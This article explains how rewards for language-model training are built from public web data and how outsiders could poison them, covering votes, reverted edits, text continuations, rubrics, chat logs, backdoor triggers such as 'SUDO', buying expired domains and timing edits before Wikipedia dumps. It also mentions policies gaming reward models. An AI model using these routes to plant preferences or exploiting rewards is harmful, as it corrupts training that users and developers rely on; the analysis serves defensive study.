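# Poisoning attacks on reward signals derived from public web data

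## What is a web-derived reward, and what does it mean to poison one?

During training, a language model receives a reward signal, a number that indicates how good its output was. Developers increasingly derive this number from the public web, using forum users' votes on one another's answers, the text of ordinary pages, answers that software extracts from documents, or live searches. A number derived this way is a web-derived reward, and anyone who can write on the web can try to manipulate it.

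Suppose a company that sells blenders pays people to answer questions on cooking forums. The answers are useful, but each one also briefly praises the company's blender, and readers vote them up. Months later, a developer copies the forum and treats the votes as judgments of quality. *WorldPM* (2025), a project on modelling human preferences, did this with Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. For each question, it took two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and marked the one with more as better. The developer's model learns what a good answer looks like from many such comparisons. If enough of the winning answers praise the blender, the model may learn to praise it too, even in conversations with people who have never visited the forum. The company would then have poisoned the reward, since poisoning means adding or changing training data so that the trained model behaves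 as the attacker wants.

Sellers of peptides and hormone therapies have already covertly flooded a Reddit community on biohacking in the hope that chatbots would pick up their posts, according to Koebler's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026). The community's moderators responded by banning new posts on both subjects. Reddit is attractive to such marketers because OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have deals to draw on its forums, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). However, these marketers wanted to influence the answers chatbots give today, and neither report describes a post that ended up in a reward.

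The second part has so far happened in the laboratory. The closest experiment to the blender case is *Best-of-Venom* (2024), which took a dataset of about 349,000 comparisons built from forum upvotes and downvotes and added comparisons that favoured mentions of a chosen name. The experimenters put these directly into the dataset, without posting anything online.

### How a reward enters training

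A language model assigns probabilities to text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its training has roughly three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text that often contains 5 to 50 trillion tokens, according to Lambert in *Lecture 1* of a public course on the later stages of training. The result is a very capable autocomplete. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, a pretrained model may name George W. Bush and then continue with text about the governor of Florida. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example conversations, and it learns to answer a question and stop.

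The third stage is reward training. The model produces responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. Some tasks are easy to score, such as arithmetic, where a program can check the answer. Most are harder. Nobody has a formula for "helpful", but people can usually say which of two answers they find more helpful, so developers collect comparisons. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The marks may come from a paid annotator, another AI model or, in the web-derived case, strangers voting on a forum.

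A reward model turns these comparisons into scores. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. To fit that number to the data, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

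The formula follows from assuming that each response has a positive strength and wins in proportion to it, so that A beats B with probability strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any real number, gives the sigmoid.

For example, a user might ask how to make soup. Response A recommends the company's blender by name, and response B explains the technique without naming a brand. An unpoisoned reward model scores A at 1 and B at 2, so the predicted chance that a reader prefers A is sigmoid(−1), or about 27%. If training on the planted answers makes the model add 2 points for the brand name, A's score rises to 3 and the predicted chance rises to sigmoid(1), or about 73%. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 points to both would change nothing. An attacker can therefore gain as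 much by lowering a rival's score as by raising a favourite's.

Training adjusts the reward model so that it predicts high chances of winning for the responses marked as chosen. The penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen beats rejected), which is 1.31 if the chosen response had a predicted chance of 27% and 0.31 if it had 73%. Training therefore favours whatever features help to predict the winners. The formula doesn't include why a response won, so if the popular soup answers are both clear and full of praise for one blender, the model can learn to give higher scores for both clarity and praise for the blender.

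Developers then use the reward in several ways. The simplest is Best-of-N, which samples N responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This doesn't change the model, but developers often fine-tune it on the selected responses afterward.

Reinforcement learning does change the model. It raises the policy's average reward while subtracting a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

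objective = average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that movement. Without the penalty, a policy can change a great deal to raise a score that is only an approximation.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces r in the Bradley-Terry formula with β × log(response's new probability / its starting probability), so training raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. Poisoned pairs therefore affect the policy directly.

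Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces a learned model of preferences with a check, such as whether the final answer matches a reference answer or whether the code passes its tests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats one common RLVR algorithm as essentially immune to poisoned preference data because it uses no outside preference labels. This is correct for preference labels, but when a developer takes a reference answer from a web page, text written by an outsider still enters the reward.

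### Backdoors, reward hacking and prompt injection

Three other problems resemble poisoning closely enough to cause confusion.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) defines backdoor attacks as poisoning attacks in which the bad behaviour appears only under very specific conditions, such as when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. In Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), the trigger was the word "SUDO". The attack aimed to produce a model that would comply with any harmful request ending in that word and behave safely otherwise, which makes a backdoor hard to notice in ordinary testing. The blender company doesn't need a trigger word because it wants everybody to see the praise. The distinction is a little blurry, though. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used a subject as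 the trigger and trained models to disparage AI whenever AI came up. By that standard, "any question about blenders" might count as a trigger too.

Reward hacking, unlike poisoning, does not require an attacker. A reward model is a stand-in for what people want, and a policy may learn to exploit a flaw in it that nobody planted. For example, reward models tend to score longer responses higher, so policies become long-winded, and the score can keep rising while quality falls. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues for the US standards agency NIST, draws the same distinction by excluding failures that arise outside adversarial use. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because training exploits a planted flaw in the same way as an accidental one. A policy that keeps recommending one blender may have learned from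 paid answers, or from a forum whose members genuinely love that blender.

Prompt injection is an attack on a model already in use. The attacker hides instructions in a page or email that the model will read while working, and the model follows them. The attack doesn't involve training, and its effect generally ends once the text is removed. Koebler also reported on research in which 13 words of retrieved text on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia were enough to make AI agents output spam fairly consistently. The peptide sellers' posts are closer to prompt injection than to poisoning, since they target what a chatbot looks up. Poisoning is slower and much less certain, but it changes the model itself, and deleting the original post afterwards does not undo the change. A single post could mislead a chatbot now and enter a model's reward data later.

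### What attackers want and what they control

Attackers who target rewards usually have one of three aims. Some want to promote or discredit a product or a claim. Others want the model to help with requests it should refuse, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. Others just want to make the model worse, which the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls an untargeted attack. Promotion is probably the easiest to carry out through a public forum, because readers will upvote a good answer that also names a brand, but are less likely to upvote instructions for a crime, which moderators would tend to remove.

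How much an attacker can achieve depends on whether they can write the text, set its label (which response counts as chosen), and choose which items in the dataset to poison. This three-part division comes from *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to rank attacks on AI models that grade other models.

Studies differ a good deal in what they assume the attacker can do, and their results are hard to compare without keeping track of those assumptions. Rando and Tramèr imagined a dishonest annotator who writes the prompts and labels the model's responses. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) assumes an annotator who can only flip labels.

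Somebody who posts on the web, by contrast, can write whatever they like, but the developer decides which pages to copy, and the label comes from other people's votes. An attack in which the attacker writes the text but does not set its label is called clean-label poisoning. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, contrasts it with dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker also manipulates the labels.

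An attacker who cannot set a label may still be able to predict it easily, which weakens the restriction. Tong and colleagues point out that an attacker can write a very good answer, put the planted feature into it, and expect it to score well. The blender company does this, but it takes effort because every planted answer has to beat the competing answers on merit. Forum votes also come from accounts that anyone can open, so an attacker may try to gain some of the second power too.

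Security researchers have generally assumed that outsiders can poison pretraining by putting content online, but cannot attack later stages, including preference data, without access that ordinary web participants lack. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) makes this distinction. That distinction is fair when hired annotators produce the preference data privately, but with a web-derived reward, outsiders do not need special access, because public text, and sometimes public votes, go directly into the stage that shapes how the model behaves.

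### Five steps that must all succeed

Having a route into the data is still a long way from controlling the model. For the blender company to get what it paid for, five things have to happen:

1. The company places its content on a page that a developer will use, and the content stays there.
2. The developer's crawler or download collects it.
3. The content survives filtering.
4. It shifts the reward, so that praise for the blender scores higher than it otherwise would.
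5. The shifted reward changes the policy, which starts to praise the blender in its own responses.

The attack fails if any one of these steps fails. The ban on peptide posts works at the first step, by keeping the content off the page. Filtering can remove most of the text collected. According to Lambert's lecture, laboratories gather 10 to 20 times as much text for pretraining as they use, so 90% or more never reaches the model. Filters for reward data may be stricter or looser. An attacker can make up for poor odds in the first three steps by posting more, since each planted answer gets its own chance of passing. The last two steps depend on the dataset as a whole and on how the developer trains with it.

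Experiments suggest that the fifth step does not necessarily follow from the fourth. Rando and Tramèr found it fairly easy to poison a reward model but surprisingly hard to carry the effect over into the policy. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes the responses and the reward model labels them, so the attacker controls neither the responses nor the labels. A bonus for some behaviour also has little effect if the policy hardly ever produces that behaviour.

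DPO has no separate reward model, but a similar gap appears there. When *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* poisoned 10% of the preference pairs, the trained models partly learned the poisoned preference, judging by the probabilities they assigned to chosen and rejected responses. On new prompts, however, the attack succeeded in only 30% of cases for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model.

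Both of these experiments, like *Best-of-Venom*, start with the poisoned pairs already in the training data. Their success rates therefore describe only the fourth and fifth steps, assuming the first three have succeeded. Estimating how likely the first three are to succeed requires other evidence.

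## How is public web data turned into rewards?

An attacker's chances of getting content into a reward depend on what data developers collect and how they decide which text counts as better. For some kinds of data, the blender company would need strangers to prefer its answer, while for others it would only need to publish a page.

### Votes and reverted edits

Human comparisons of model responses are expensive, so the datasets that researchers fine-tuned on in 2021 typically held only thousands or tens of thousands of pairs. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tried to get more out of such a dataset by first training the model on millions of pairs built from public sites. They called this stage preference model pretraining.

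About 70% of the pairs came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote count scored −1. For each question, the researchers sampled two answers with different scores and treated the higher-scoring one as better. One upvote is enough to beat an answer with none, but the logarithm makes large vote counts matter less. Answers with 12 and 20 upvotes both score 4, so they don't form a pair unless the asker accepts one of them. Accepting the 12-vote answer raises its score to 5 and makes it the winner. The asker therefore has considerable influence over the label, and anyone can ask a question.

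The researchers took 1.1 million pairs of comment threads from Reddit that differed only in the last comment, and treated the comment with more upvotes as the better one. They removed deleted comments and bots, and used only subreddits (Reddit's topic communities) that they believed had the best data. These include gadgets, SkincareAddiction and EatCheapAndHealthy, where a product recommendation would hardly stand out.

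Wikipedia keeps every past version of a page, and editors often leave a note when they undo a change. Askell and colleagues found edits whose notes mentioned reverting "suspected vandalism" and extracted the affected sections before and after each edit. They labelled the restored text as better and the vandalised text as worse, which gave 1.4 million pairs without any reader votes.

A vandal therefore writes the rejected side of a pair, which is a poor way to promote a product but might help discredit one. An attacker could repeatedly insert crude praise for a rival's blender and wait for editors to remove it, creating examples in which praise for that blender is rejected. To get text onto the preferred side, an attacker would need a revert with the right note. Since the rule relies on that note, a false accusation of vandalism might work, at least until other editors noticed. Nobody appears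 to have tested either attack.

Before training, the researchers turned each pair in which A beats B into two comparisons. In one, A with the label "good" beats A with the label "bad", and in the other, B with the label "bad" beats B with the label "good". The model learned to sort texts into good and bad instead of ranking them finely. On average, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5 points with 500 human pairs and by 2 points with 5,000. The researchers suspected that a model has to unlearn part of a fine ranking when it moves on to different preferences. If so, later training on private comparisons might also erase part of a planted preference, but the study did not test this.

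Anthropic did not release its Reddit pairs, but the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) is a public counterpart. It contains 385,563 comparisons between Reddit comments from 18 subreddits. Two of those subreddits, on cooking and baking, supply a quarter of the comparisons, so the blender company would have found plenty of suitable threads.

SHP's creators wanted to correct for a bias in Reddit scores. Early comments tend to collect more votes because more people see them. SHP therefore includes a pair only if the comment with the higher score is also the newer one. Suppose one comment appears at noon and gets 40 points, and another appears at 3 p.m. and gets 60. The later comment won despite less exposure, so the pair goes in. If the noon comment had the 60 points, SHP would leave the pair out, because its lead might only reflect the head start. (A numbered rule on the dataset's card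 gives the opposite order. The explanation on the same card contradicts it, as does a data field for how many seconds later the preferred comment appeared, so the numbered rule is probably a slip.)

Other rules narrow the field further:

- The post must have at least 10 points and each comment at least 2. A comment starts with 1 point, so a single upvote can be enough.
- Neither comment may come from a moderator, a deleted account or the person who wrote the post.
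- The post must date from before 2023, and its author must not have edited it. The card lists no such condition for comments.
- The creators began with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts in each subreddit and searched for similar ones, up to 7,500 posts in total, with at most 50 comments from each.

An outsider's main difficulty would have been getting into a popular thread, since comments on obscure posts had little chance of selection. Winning a comparison there was easier. A later comment with 3 points is preferred to an earlier one with 2, although the card suggests that developers may want to train only on pairs with a larger gap, such as twice the score. The card also warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

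SHP's creators intended it for training reward models, and their own 3-billion-parameter model predicted the preferred comment in 72.8% of test pairs. The original dataset stops at 2022, so new Reddit posts can't poison it. Researchers still use it as a test bed, and it is the dataset *Best-of-Venom* poisoned.

The Qwen team at Alibaba applied the same idea on a much larger scale in *WorldPM*. To choose a forum, the team trained separate copies of the same model on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better response a higher score, the Stack Exchange model reached 84.4%, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. It also led on the other four tests. The team therefore dropped Reddit and Quora, gathered about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, and trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.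 Answers planted on a Stack Exchange site might have reached these models, unlike answers planted on a cooking subreddit.

An answer needed only a small lead in votes to be labeled the winner. When the team sorted pairs by the size of the lead, pairs with a lead of one or two votes worked about as well as pairs with a lead of 11 or more, doing about five points worse on RewardBench and four points better on another test, RM-Bench. The team counted acceptance by the questioner as one extra vote. Most replies had fewer than 10 upvotes, so an attacker who can buy or fake one or two votes could often decide a label.

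The team also tried to clean the votes by discarding pairs that an existing reward model ranked differently from the voters. This raised the RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4% with Quora data, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% with Stack Exchange data. The team still argued against such filtering, saying it replaces the public's preferences with those of the filtering model. Leaving the votes unfiltered is reasonable if the aim is to learn what people like, but it also means accepting the winners that voters choose, whatever their reasons.

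Preferences learned on one subject carried over to others. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site scored 83.3% on RewardBench, almost as high as the one trained on the whole network. A preference planted in one part of a forum might also carry over to other subjects, although the experiment did not test that.

*WorldPM* also offers unusually direct evidence of practical use. The Qwen team trained two reward models on its private comparisons, one of them starting from WorldPM. It then used each to train QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The policy trained with the WorldPM-based reward did better on all five of the team's in-house tests. The team highlights gains of 4 to 8%, which matches the results for code (7.9 points), instruction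 following (5.0) and creative writing (4.6), but the gains were smaller in mathematics (2.3) and open-ended questions (1.1). The WorldPM-based reward model was trained on forum votes before the private comparisons, so a preference planted in the votes would have had to persist through the later training to affect the policy.

Votes can also reach a policy indirectly, through a series of judge models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used LitBench, a collection of paired Reddit stories written for the same prompt, in which the story with more votes wins. Filters on vote margin, posting time and length had already removed weaker pairs. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. They then used this judge to label about 21,800 pairs and trained smaller judges on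 those labels. The smaller judges compared new stories that the policies wrote during training.

Reddit votes therefore affect the policy only through two models. An attacker would need to influence the large judge strongly enough for its labels to pass on the attacker's preference. Accuracy tests might not reveal whether that had happened, since a judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of the policy it produced. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that answered directly produced policies with a higher peak rating from the large judge.

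### Raw text

Even a page without votes contains a comparison of sorts, because its author continued the text in one way and not in another. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, built a reward model from this alone:

1. Join web pages into one long stream and cut it into pieces of 1,536 tokens.
2. Split each piece into a prefix of 512 tokens and a continuation of 1,024.
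3. Take a batch of B pieces. For each prefix, treat its true continuation as chosen and the other B − 1 continuations in the batch as rejected.
4. Train the reward model to give the true continuation a higher score than the others.

With a batch of three pieces about soup, bicycle repair and tax returns, the soup prefix should score higher with the rest of the soup page than with either of the other two continuations. The loss is the Bradley-Terry penalty averaged over all such comparisons:

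loss = average over all i and all j ≠ i of −log sigmoid(s(pᵢ, rᵢ) − s(pᵢ, rⱼ))

Here s(p, r) is the score for continuation r after prefix p. A batch of 32 pieces gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons, all without human labels. The researchers added a second term, 0.01 times the average squared score of the chosen and rejected continuations, to keep the scores close to zero. Without this term the scores can drift, and a few extreme ones can distort Best-of-N selection. In a test on school-level maths problems, Best-of-N gained about 5 points with the term and 2.8 without it.

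The researchers used 11 million tokens of mathematical web text, which is very little for a language model. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench, and by up to 16.1 points on its maths part. These are the highest gains reached during training, compared with the same model before its scoring layer was trained. Accuracy started low, at an average of about 26% for untrained versions, and the trained model scored 36.2% overall.

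When the researchers cut text only at the ends of sentences, the overall gain shrank to 0.8 points. They attribute the difference to the fact that cutting anywhere often put neighbouring pieces of the same page into one batch, so the rejected continuations were on the right subject and harder to rule out.

Fan and colleagues also used a larger reward model of this kind to train policies with GRPO. A small Llama model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. With an untrained scoring layer, the same reward model still raised the score to 39.9%, so learning from web pages accounted for only about 2 of the 15 points gained. It added about one point in each of three other comparisons.

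This method is attractive to an attacker because nobody votes on the responses. The author of a page writes both the prefix and the continuation, and publishing them makes the continuation the chosen response. In effect the attacker sets the label, so the restriction that defines clean-label poisoning does not apply. An attacker might not need their own website, since one example from the training data is a physics forum thread that includes users' comments.

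The loss limits what a planted continuation can teach the model, though. Each continuation is the preferred text in B − 1 comparisons after its own prefix and the rejected text in another B − 1 after the other prefixes. If a planted continuation praises the blender, the brand name is preferred and rejected equally often, so training does little to make the model favour the name everywhere. But the model can still learn that praise for the blender belongs after a passage about soup, and praise in answers about soup is what the blender company wants. This is only an inference from the formula, because Fan and colleagues did not plant anything.

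*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, October 2026), from a related group, extended the approach to images. It treated 70,000 image captions as chosen and paired each with a rejected version, usually made by changing a detail. For example, the fence in "two brown horses beside a red fence" becomes blue. The two captions match in style and almost exactly in length, which pushes the model to rely on the facts. A simple program makes the edits and produced 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds.

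The researchers left the vision-language model unchanged and trained only a small scoring layer on top of one of its intermediate layers. The largest version beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by 6.6 points on one benchmark for judging responses about images and roughly matched it on two others. The researchers used human labels only to choose which intermediate layer to read.

Where captions come from web pages, whoever writes the caption controls the chosen side. In a simplified model by Li and colleagues, if a fraction η of the original captions is correct, the correct caption leads by log(η / (1 − η)) on average. The lead is about 2.2 when 90% are correct and turns negative when fewer than half are. Random mistakes are unlikely to make most captions in a large collection wrong, but an attacker who concentrates on one product might make most of that product's captions wrong.

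The study also trained two scoring layers on separate halves of the edited captions. They did about equally well on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in how well they judged invented details. A reward can therefore change in ways that a benchmark score does not reveal, so a planted change might also go unnoticed.

### Reference answers and rubrics

RLVR needs questions with known answers, and people have written only so many of those. Several groups have turned to ordinary documents for more.

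Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), a team led by Microsoft Research, proposed Reinforcement Pre-Training, which turns every position in a text into a question about what comes next. The model reads the text up to that point, reasons and then makes a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. The team trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 4,428 competition maths problems with solutions, collected from sites such as the wiki and forum of Art of Problem Solving. At the hardest positions, the trained model predicted the next token correctly 23.8% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the model it started from.

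The team argues that a fixed rule leaves less room for reward hacking than a learned reward model does, which is plausible because there is no learned score to exploit. That advantage doesn't extend to poisoning, because the rule compares the prediction with whatever the page's author wrote, true or not. The method may even focus training on the parts an attacker cares about, because the team saved effort by skipping positions where a small model found the next token easy to predict. Many brand names could follow "the best blender for soup is the", so that position would probably count as hard and stay in.

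*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a project at Tencent, relaxed the requirement for an exact match. The policy predicted the next sentence, or a missing sentence in the middle of a passage, and another model gave a reward of 1 if the prediction meant the same as the original text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one small model improved from 31.3% to 39.4%. The training text came from sources such as Wikipedia, the preprint site arXiv and threaded online conversations, so members of the public had written much of it. The team used fixed rules and a language model to remove near-duplicates and low-quality text, but neither would obviously remove a well-written answer that recommends a product.

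Other pipelines use a language model to write the questions. Webscale-RL (Cen and colleagues, 2026) produces short-answer questions from pretraining documents and rewards the policy for matching the answer, according to *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026). Short answers suit facts and numbers but not advice or explanation, so the ARES pipeline adds a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for grading a longer response.

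ARES starts from public collections of web pages and PDF files. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a document and writes a question that makes sense on its own, a reference answer and a rubric. During training, a judge model scores the policy's response on each criterion from 0 to 1:

reward = sum over all criteria of (weight × judge's score)

Negative weights penalise common faults. The final dataset has 101,847 questions with about 11 criteria each. Medicine, commerce, and travel and lifestyle together make up 38% of the questions, which means many questions are about subjects where someone has something to sell.

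Suppose the blender company publishes a helpful guide to making soup, and ARES turns it into a question about how to get a smooth texture. The rubric might give 5 points for explaining the technique, 3 for advice on blending hot liquid safely and 2 for recommending the company's blender. A complete answer that recommends the blender would earn 10 points, and an equally good answer that doesn't would earn 8. The company's page would have influenced both the question and the rubric, even though the company wrote neither.

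This might not happen often, because Gemini could well ignore the advertising and a further check might remove the item. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks whether the question stands on its own, whether the answer is faithful to the document, and whether the criteria are well formed. These checks guard against the generator's mistakes but do not establish that the document is true, so a faithful summary of a false page can pass.

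A small Qwen model trained with the rubrics averaged 52.7 across seven benchmarks, compared with 48.3 for the same model trained with right-or-wrong rewards in the style of Webscale-RL. The difference was largest in instruction following, where the scores were 54.9 and 35.6. Developers therefore have a good reason to extend automatic rewards to advice and other open-ended subjects, where answers are harder to check independently than in arithmetic.

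### Chat logs

Conversations with chatbots also contain judgments. A user who replies "that's wrong, try again" or thanks the chatbot has rated the previous answer. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on such reactions from the logs of a public chat service.

An outsider has unusual freedom here because the same person writes the question and the reaction. The blender company could ask about soup many times, praise every answer that mentions its product and complain about the rest. But the chatbot writes the answers, so the company would have to either wait for a mention of the blender or ask questions that lead to one.

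### Use at the leading laboratories

Of these developers, only the Qwen team describes putting a reward model trained on web votes into its internal training pipeline, and *WorldPM* does not show which released models, if any, came out of that work. Anthropic's study shows that the company experimented with forum votes in 2021, but not that it still uses them. The Microsoft and Tencent papers also describe research rather than the training of a particular product.

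According to the Qwen team's account of the field, by 2025 developers could score mathematics and code with fixed rules, and they increasingly used retrieved documents to check facts. They still needed learned reward models for subjective qualities, such as good writing. This suggests that web text is most likely to affect rewards through the retrieved documents and the data used to train the reward models.

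None of these works reveals what goes into current rewards at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Reddit's deals with OpenAI and Alphabet do not show that either company uses votes as a reward. An outside attacker might therefore have to post on many sites without knowing which ones affect the rewards.

The table sets out who or what determines the label in each pipeline, and which parts an outsider could write.

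| Pipeline | Source of the label | What an outsider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange pairs (Askell and colleagues; *WorldPM*) | Votes, plus acceptance by the questioner | Answers, their own votes, and acceptance on questions they ask |
| Wikipedia reverts (Askell and colleagues) | Editors who undo suspected vandalism | The rejected text, and possibly the chosen text through a false revert |
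| SHP (Stanford) | Reddit scores, if the newer comment leads | Comments and their own votes, but only up to 2022 |
| Reddit stories (Raychev and colleagues) | Votes, then a judge model trained on them | Stories and their own votes, at the first stage only |
| Continuations of web text (Fan and colleagues) | The order of text on the page | The text and, in effect, the label |
| Edited image captions (Li and colleagues) | A program that alters the original caption | The chosen caption, where captions come from the web |
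| Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong and colleagues) | An exact match with the text that follows | The text, and so the reference answer |
| Next-sentence prediction at Tencent (Li and colleagues) | A model that compares meanings | The text, and so the reference answer |
| Webscale-RL and ARES (Li and colleagues) | Answers or rubrics that a model writes from a document | The document, but not the question, answer or rubric |
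| WildReward | Users' reactions to a chatbot | Questions and reactions, but not the chatbot's answers |

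## Can web content be swapped after it is vetted, or just before it is copied?

A web page can change after a developer checks it but before the developer downloads it. Whoever controls the page during that gap, which lasts years for some datasets, decides what enters the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023; presented at a security conference in 2024) measured how an attacker with little money could exploit the gap. Most earlier research on poisoning had assumed that the poisoned data was already in the dataset, while this study examined how it could get there.

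### Buying expired addresses

Some datasets are too large or legally awkward to distribute as files. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, would take up several hundred terabytes. Its makers instead publish a list of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images. The captions are fixed in the list, but the owner of an address can replace the image there at any time. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what an address serves after the dataset's maker has looked at it.

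An attacker can swap web content after it is vetted without breaking into the website. Owners rent domain names and lose them if they stop paying. Anyone can then buy a lapsed name and serve new content from its old addresses.

To find out how much of a dataset an attacker could buy, the researchers looked up every domain in ten image datasets. They ran the lookups from two data centres, once in May 2022 and once in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale. They left out names that belonged to resellers, since buying those is often slow and expensive. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000 images) for $60 a year.

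The table shows what $1,000 would have bought. Its first three rows are datasets that came out after the first version of the study.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | at least 0.01% | not measured |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | at least 0.02% | not measured |
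| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | at least 0.01% | not measured |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% | at least 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% | at least 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
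| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | no figure |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

Older datasets are generally easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that an attacker could already buy control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the first domains had expired in the meantime.

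Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterward, so the researchers also measured how many still do. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged every request from August 2022 onward, and answered every image request with a "not found" error. Ordinary web crawlers visit such domains too, so the researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, including some from all six, and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. For CC-3M, this cut 2,401 visitors a month to 64. Even so, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

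The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already tried the attack by checking for changed images on domains with new owners. In CC-3M they found one such domain, where the new owner, a reseller, returned an advertisement for every image. In LAION-400M about 183 million images had changed by August 2022, but they found no malicious changes among the few thousand domains they sampled. The search ended in 2022, so it can't rule out later attacks.

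### What 1,000 swapped images can do

An attacker who buys a domain controls the images but not their captions. To test whether controlling the images is enough, Carlini and colleagues poisoned their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a version of CLIP on it. CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a text. It can classify an image by choosing the best match from many object names.

The researchers chose ten target labels, such as "apple". For each label, they found 1,000 images that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains available to buy, and replaced them with copies of one unrelated picture. The domains for all ten labels would have cost less than $1,000 in total. Each label's 1,000 copies made up only 0.00025% of the dataset, but the trained model gave the picture the attacker's label in six of the ten cases.

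In a second test, they paired ten harmless pictures with captions that the dataset marked as unsafe. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which relies on CLIP, then flagged about 90% of the pictures. A company could in principle use this method to get a photograph of a rival's product flagged.

Ten pictures per test is a small sample. Each success also involved one specific picture, and changing a model's response to a single photograph of a blender is much easier than changing its response to blenders in general.

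The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers agreed, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them. This is slightly exaggerated, since two of the face datasets had the checks, though most download tools ignored them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal a changed file. Users can still skip the check, and the three datasets from 2023 came without hashes.

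### Editing just before the copy

Wikipedia presents a different problem for an attacker, because editors undo most vandalism within minutes. But Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, so developers usually train on dumps, the complete copies it publishes for download. Frontrunning poisoning means making an edit just before a scheduled copy, so that it is copied before editors undo it and stays in the dump permanently.

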